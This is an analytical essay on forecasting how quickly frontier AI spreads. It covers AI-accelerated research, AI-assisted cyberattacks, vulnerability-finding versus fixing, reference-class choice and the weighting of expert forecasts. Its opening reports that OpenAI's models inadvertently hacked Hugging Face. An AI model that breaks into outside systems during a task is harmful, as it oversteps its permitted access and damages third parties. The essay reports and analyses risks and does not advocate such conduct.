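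A laboratory's models can also affect outsiders by accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI developers can use their models to build better ones before anyone else adopts them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

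OpenAI's systems still perform unevenly. According to a November update covered in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Shares of work do not show how much faster research goes, since a laboratory could automate a quarter of its tasks and still wait for the rest. The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings:

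- Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. On that guess, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.
- When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times.

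The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Even so, the estimate matters for any forecast that adds a deployment lag to a capability date. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, a capability expected in four years would arrive in two. Firms might still take just as long to adopt it, but they would start two years sooner.

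### Misuse by a few people

Suppose that 10,000 people would attempt a serious cyberattack if they had a capable enough model, and that each person who has one succeeds with a probability of 1% a year. When only 1% of them have the model, the chance of at least one success within a year is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

When 10% have it, a successful attack is almost certain. By contrast, if all firms were the same size and AI raised output by 10% at the 1% that used it, national output would rise by only 0.1%. The attack example assumes that each person's chance of success is independent. In practice, a common defence, such as a fix to a widely used program, could stop many attackers at once.

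Recent cyberattacks are an example of AI having effects before it is widely used. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). At the time, only about a quarter of American firms used AI in any business function.

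The NCSC gave no count of attacks, and some of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. The NCSC found that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

Attackers also have to adopt AI, so misuse has its own deployment lag. But criminals can use cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access, and they don't need approval from regulators or auditors. They can also tolerate a high failure rate, because a failed attempt usually does them little harm. Like a Go professional who downloads a program overnight, they can start using AI sooner than a hospital can.

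### Finding flaws and fixing them

One user with a good model can find a flaw in a program, but removing it takes the program's maintainers and everyone who runs it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations its strongest models for finding flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out the public record at the start of November:

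| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported as found | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

The count of 217 comes from VulnCheck, a security company that sells data on such flaws, and it is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard counts as reported. The public figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Still, the gap between findings and fixes is widening. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000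 new findings since September and only 15 new entries marked fixed.

People have to check most findings before anyone can fix them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from its scans of open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000. Some of the checking then falls to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and examined 34, of which 19 were not security flaws. KIberblick, a much smaller scanning project, checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Careful checking therefore seems to bring a much higher rate of repair, though it limits how many flaws a project can report.

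A published fix protects only those who install it. If 1,000 organisations use a faulty program and half of those still exposed install the fix each month, about 16 remain exposed after six months, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

Replacing cryptography takes longer still, because organisations must first find every place where they use it and then change systems that have to work together. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the new weaknesses before almost anyone else and have unusually skilled engineers, but they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography until the first half of 2027, though critical ones will move earlier.

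### How far outside bottlenecks slow these effects

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI improving its own design would not produce superintelligence, because it could not remove the outside bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. For AI research, these include the chips and time that experiments need. If AI speeds up a share *f* of research time by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

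1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

With *f* = 0.6 and *s* = 5, research goes about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research could go at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the time would remain. Better models might raise that limit by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than its measures of coding and experiments suggest, and its staff still choose the priorities.

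This is a good argument against assuming that research will accelerate without limit. It does not justify expecting AI to take decades to affect research, since METR's estimate suggests that it has already begun to do so. A doubling of speed also does not show that control is about to fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

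Checking can also slow laboratory discoveries. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can confirm a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme by running it, but subtler results often need human experts to check them, even when they come with a formal proof. This review may add weeks or months, but it involves a few specialists rather than a whole industry.

Defenders can use AI too, and those with enough staff already benefit. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. But automatic repair was unreliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models rarely closed every route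 to a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Developers have since replaced both models, so newer ones may do better. The NCSC's chief technologist for architecture expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The reply about bottlenecks therefore works less well for security than for employment. When a bank takes years to reorganise around AI, the delay protects its clerks' jobs, but a similar delay in adopting AI for defence leaves the bank exposed to attackers who adopted AI in weeks.

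### What the lag can forecast

| Forecast | What it mostly depends on | Value of the deployment lag |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and productivity | How many firms use AI, and how deeply | High |
| Total damage from AI-assisted attacks | How quickly defenders adopt AI compared with attackers | Moderate |
| First serious misuse | When a few capable people can get a strong enough model | Low |
| Pace of AI research | Developers' own use of AI, and their supply of chips | Low |

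Past delays remain a useful guide to AI's effects on employment and productivity, because those effects add up across millions of workplaces. One firm that replaces its accountants with AI hardly changes the national figures. For new scientific results, forecasters need to estimate separately when a discovery will be made and when it will be used. The discovery may take place inside a single company, while its use may have to wait for factories, trials or new software.

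A forecast of the first serious misuse can start from the date when any model becomes capable enough, then add the time until people who would misuse it can get a similar one, perhaps as an open-weight model about half a year later. Stolen or resold access could shorten this delay, but some attacks could take longer because they need skills or equipment that a model does not supply. None of these adjustments depends on how long an average firm takes to adopt AI.

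## Choosing and weighting reference classes for frontier AI

Past delays are most useful for forecasting employment and productivity, but AI resembles, in some way, three precedents that give very different forecasts. An AI tool could become common among its likely users within months, as some free apps have, in up to five years, as Go programs did among professionals, or in about 35 years, the time electric motors took to supply half of American factory power.

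### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and these can support opposite conclusions. In *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and we can't tell from the two statistics alone which one to use.

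The obvious solution is to look only at English people with tuberculosis who have lived in Madeira, which works if there have been enough of them. A similarly narrow class for frontier AI, such as general-purpose models that people use over the internet, has hardly any members and a record of only a few years. A broad class, such as important technologies, has plenty of members, but most of them have little in common with AI. Forecasters can measure how fast the technologies in each class spread, but they still have to decide which class AI belongs to.

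People who forecast when advanced AI will arrive have the same problem choosing a reference class. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures" among the classes in use. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* compares several outside views and finds that only one supports an early date. The essay suggests this is why people prefer METR's chart of task lengths to the other methods. If forecasters choose a class because they like the forecast it produces, the outside view adds nothing to the opinion they started with.

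### Does Barnett's argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, complained that Barnett's 2021 argument for long timelines "proves too much". He pointed out that it would apply to almost any technology, including self-driving cars, 3D printing, reusable rockets, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets. Nobody would forecast fifty years for all of those, and smartphones reached a third of American adults in under four years. The argument would also have applied to AI at any date. Somebody making it in 1981 would have forecast a wait until 2031, only ten years after Barnett wrote.

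Barnett answered that he was adding evidence to the debate, not weighing all of it. He thought existing forecasts had left out deployment lag and regulation, and so should be later. He avoided the general point that the outside view favours long timelines because many people had already made it and he expected forecasters to know it. Kokotajlo agreed that Barnett's factors made the date later, but only by about five years, and thought many other considerations made it earlier.

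Kokotajlo is right about the fifty years, because if an argument gives the same number for rockets and smartphones, that number cannot be based on facts about either. The point about 1981 is weaker, at least against the argument from past delays. A deployment lag starts when a machine can do the work, not when somebody makes a forecast. No computer could draft a contract in 1981, so the lag for that task had not begun.

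Barnett made the same objection to another reader, who had argued that competition would force every country to adopt AI. If one country could save the wages of millions of drivers by letting AI drive its vehicles, the reader said, others would have to follow. Barnett replied that by this reasoning no country could over-regulate nuclear power, yet he thought nearly all of them did. The reader answered that nuclear power was not cheap enough. Even old reactors that had paid off their construction costs produced electricity at about $29 per megawatt-hour, roughly the same as gas or solar.

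The disagreement was over what had delayed nuclear power. If it was regulation, AI could face similar delays in hospitals and other regulated settings. But the case is little guide to software that costs a few dollars an hour to run if the cause was cost.

### Two readings of the same history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AI's future are mostly about how to read the history of technology, not about AI itself. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In their account, the two camps give different answers to three questions that nobody can settle scientifically:

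- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, continue at a steady rate or stall?

Their best example is the long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks each technology eventually levels off but a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially. Modis thinks overall progress follows an S-curve and will level off too. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research, so they drew opposite conclusions from largely the same evidence.

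Exponential and S-curve extrapolations have both failed before. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

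Their claim applies better to arguments about the whole course of technology than to forecasts of deployment. A hospital can decide whether to buy diagnostic software without settling whether a machine can think. Researchers can also test some explanations of a particular delay, as Shin and colleagues did when they compared Go professionals with conscripts who had no access to the programs. But interpretation still matters, because economic historians disagree about how much of the delay in electrifying factories came from waiting for cheap power and how much from slow reorganisation, and the answer changes what electrification implies for AI.

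### Choosing precedents by cause

Electricity comes up constantly in this debate, partly because it is famous and partly because Paul David told its story so well. Neither is a reason to expect AI to spread at the same speed. A better approach is to choose precedents that were slow for reasons that also apply to the use of AI in question:

1. Define the outcome, including who uses the AI, for what, how deeply and what share of them counts as wide deployment.
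2. List what still stands between today's product and that outcome. Leave out anything already in place, such as internet access for office workers.
3. For each obstacle, find a case in which it caused much of the delay, and use only that part of the delay. For robot factories, the useful part of the electric car's history is the growth in production after 2010, not the century after 1900.
4. Work out whether people can deal with the obstacles at the same time. If approval takes five years and reorganisation takes four, a hospital that waits for approval before it reorganises needs nine years. One that does both at once needs five.
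5. Test each precedent on what has already happened. The trend for household technologies, for example, was far too slow for ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to casual use of chatbots.

The table rates how much each cause contributed to the delay in each case, counting from the early demonstrations.

| Case | Unfinished technology | Approval | Physical build-out | Missing networks | Reorganisation |
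|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Main | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Self-driving cars | Main | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Electric vehicles | Some | Little | Main | Some | Little |
| The internet | Some | Some | Some | Main | Some |
| Factory electricity | Some | Little | Some | Some | Main |
| Chess and Go programs | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |

These ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Without the emergency of 2020, approval would be a main cause of delay for mRNA vaccines, as Moderna's flu vaccine shows. Someone who thinks factories electrified late mostly because they lacked cheap electricity would rate missing networks, rather than reorganisation, as the main cause. For the internet, reorganisation mattered little to households but a great deal to firms that wanted to link their stock records to their suppliers.

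The table also leaves out demand, which is what the Picturephone lacked.

### Coding agents, medical diagnosis and household robots

Coding agents are closest to chess and Go programs, so a sensible starting estimate is a few years from first product to wide use. The match is weaker if the forecast is about agents that change a bank's payment system without supervision. Rare failures would be expensive, as with self-driving cars, and the bank would have to reorganise how it reviews and approves changes.

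For AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor, the closest reference class is the last stage of mRNA vaccine development, which suggests about five years for trials and approval. Clinics would then have to change how they refer patients and get paid, which is more like factories adopting electricity. Wide deployment within five years of the first human trials would therefore need something unusual, such as a government paying for parallel trials and buying the product in advance.

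A household robot that can cook and clean combines the problems of self-driving cars and electric vehicles. Homes are as varied as streets, and a robot that drops a pan of hot oil can do serious harm, so developers have to remove many rare failures. They also have to build the machines. If robots spread at the pace of electric cars after 2010, there would be about 80 million after 15 years, enough for about 60% of American households but less than 4% of the world's. Unlike many car buyers, families would not have an old machine to wear out first.

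The same frontier model could power all three products, so a single estimate of how long AI takes to spread would be wrong for at least two of them.

### Weighting several classes

Forecasters often cannot tell which precedent will fit. Suppose they are asked whether, within five years, at least half of American accounting firms will regularly let AI agents prepare complete tax returns. Adoption might resemble that of Go programs, because accountants can install an agent and check the results. It might resemble that of factory electricity, because firms may have to reorganise their work first. Or the tax authorities might demand trials and approval, as with a new medical product.

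For illustration, suppose these classes give a 90%, 25% and 2% chance of wide deployment within five years. The combined forecast is the weighted average

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each *p* is the chance according to one class and each *w* is the forecaster's probability that this class is the right one. The weights add up to 1. A forecaster who gives weights of 0.4 to Go programs, 0.4 to factory electricity and 0.2 to medical products gets

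0.4 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 46%.

Another forecaster, who thinks approval is more likely to be necessary, uses weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and gets about 29%. The two forecasters agree about every precedent, so the 17-percentage-point difference between their estimates comes entirely from the weights.

Forecasters should average the probabilities, not the delays. If the typical delays in the three classes were 3, 10 and 25 years, the first forecaster's average delay would be about ten years. That makes wide deployment within five years look unlikely, although averaging the probabilities gives a nearly even chance of it.

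The weights also describe uncertainty about which obstacle will limit the speed of deployment. They don't suit obstacles that are certain to apply. If agents definitely needed medical-style approval, the forecast could be no higher than 2%, even if accountants could install them easily.

### Updating the weights

Early evidence can change the weights. Suppose that after one year, 15% of accounting firms let agents prepare complete returns. Such fast uptake would be fairly likely if tax work resembled Go, unlikely if firms first had to reorganise, and very unlikely if they needed approval. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence under that class, then divides each product by their sum so that the new weights add to 1.

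| Class | Weight before | Probability of the evidence | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Factory electricity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Medical products | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The products total 0.242, and the new weights add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. If the three five-year chances stay the same, the forecast rises from 46% to 79%, and the second forecaster's rises from 29% to about 70%. One good piece of evidence therefore roughly halves the gap between the two forecasts.

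The calculation goes badly wrong if the forecaster treats evidence about one kind of use as evidence about another. Suppose the forecaster learns instead that 60% of accountants use a chatbot to draft emails. They can do that without reorganising their firm or getting approval, so the finding is almost as likely under one reference class as under another. If its probabilities under the classes are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4, the forecast rises only from 46% to 49%. A forecaster who treated drafting emails as equivalent to preparing tax returns would raise it to 79%.

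Light use can spread much faster than deep use, as it did when American firms first went online. Generative AI looks similar so far, since Bick and colleagues found that its growth at work came from new users rather than heavier use. This growth is good evidence that workers have access to AI and want to try it. Better evidence of deep use would be the share of tax returns that AI agents prepare from start to finish, or the share of firms that have changed who reviews those returns.

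### What experts and markets forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel to forecast deep use directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first answers from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. The median expert expected Americans to use generative AI in 18% of their work hours in 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median member of the public expected 10%.

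One of the panel's adoption forecasts can now be checked. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, lists the panel's medians for three years. The table compares them with results from the survey named in the panel's question, which put the share at 4.1% in November 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The last two columns extrapolate from the survey results, one assuming the same percentage-point increase each year and the other the same percentage increase.

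| End of year | Panel's median | Steady points | Steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2027 | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 18% | 13% | 24% |

The forecast for 2025 was somewhat too low, largely because the institute had shown panellists an out-of-date starting figure of 2%. They expected the share to double from there. It had already reached 4.1% in late 2024 and grew by about 40% over the following year, so the panellists overestimated its growth.

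The same mistake makes the forecast for 2030 hard to interpret. Going from 2% to 18% is a ninefold increase, which would give 37% if applied to 4.1%. Panellists who were thinking about growth would presumably have given a higher number with the right starting figure, but 18% may still be what they meant if they were thinking about how much office work AI could plausibly assist.

The prediction markets add little. The 2027 market gave a slightly better than even chance that the share would be below 10%, and a 14% chance that it would be below 5%. The 2026 survey makes a share below 5% very unlikely, so the prices are probably old or based on too few trades. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* had its midpoint between 20% and 25%, a little above the experts' estimate, but it also had very little trading.

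The panel's median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030. Use is still low even where the cars already operate. USC Schaeffer (2026) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County that spring and found that only a small minority used driverless taxis.

The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support, up from 6%. None of the five causes in the table of past cases would delay that by much. The history of electric motors therefore doesn't help with this forecast, which depends on how many people will want an AI companion.

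Experts' forecasts seem to have been less accurate on capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, in which the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours.

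One adoption forecast is too little evidence to show that experts predict adoption better than capability. That forecast was also easier to make, because its target was only months away and the quantity it predicted changes slowly. But we would expect this contrast if better models do not quickly remove the other causes of delay.

In the same survey, experts compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. Among those who had also answered in 2025, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on the level of electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. They were ranking importance, so the result does not imply that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

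Employment forecasts suggest a delay between adoption and its effects. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects predictions from the public, the median forecast is for American employment to change by +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. One forecaster there expects slow adoption to limit the early effects, but warns that heavy users could put competitive pressure on everyone else and speed up the adjustment.

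Long-range forecasts of automation are much less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between surveys only a year apart. They also complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose judgement to trust.

AI adoption is one of the easier areas in which to test the weights, because the worker survey appears every quarter and the Census Bureau's survey of firms every two weeks. A forecaster can write down what each reference class implies for the next two quarters, then adjust the weights when the results arrive.
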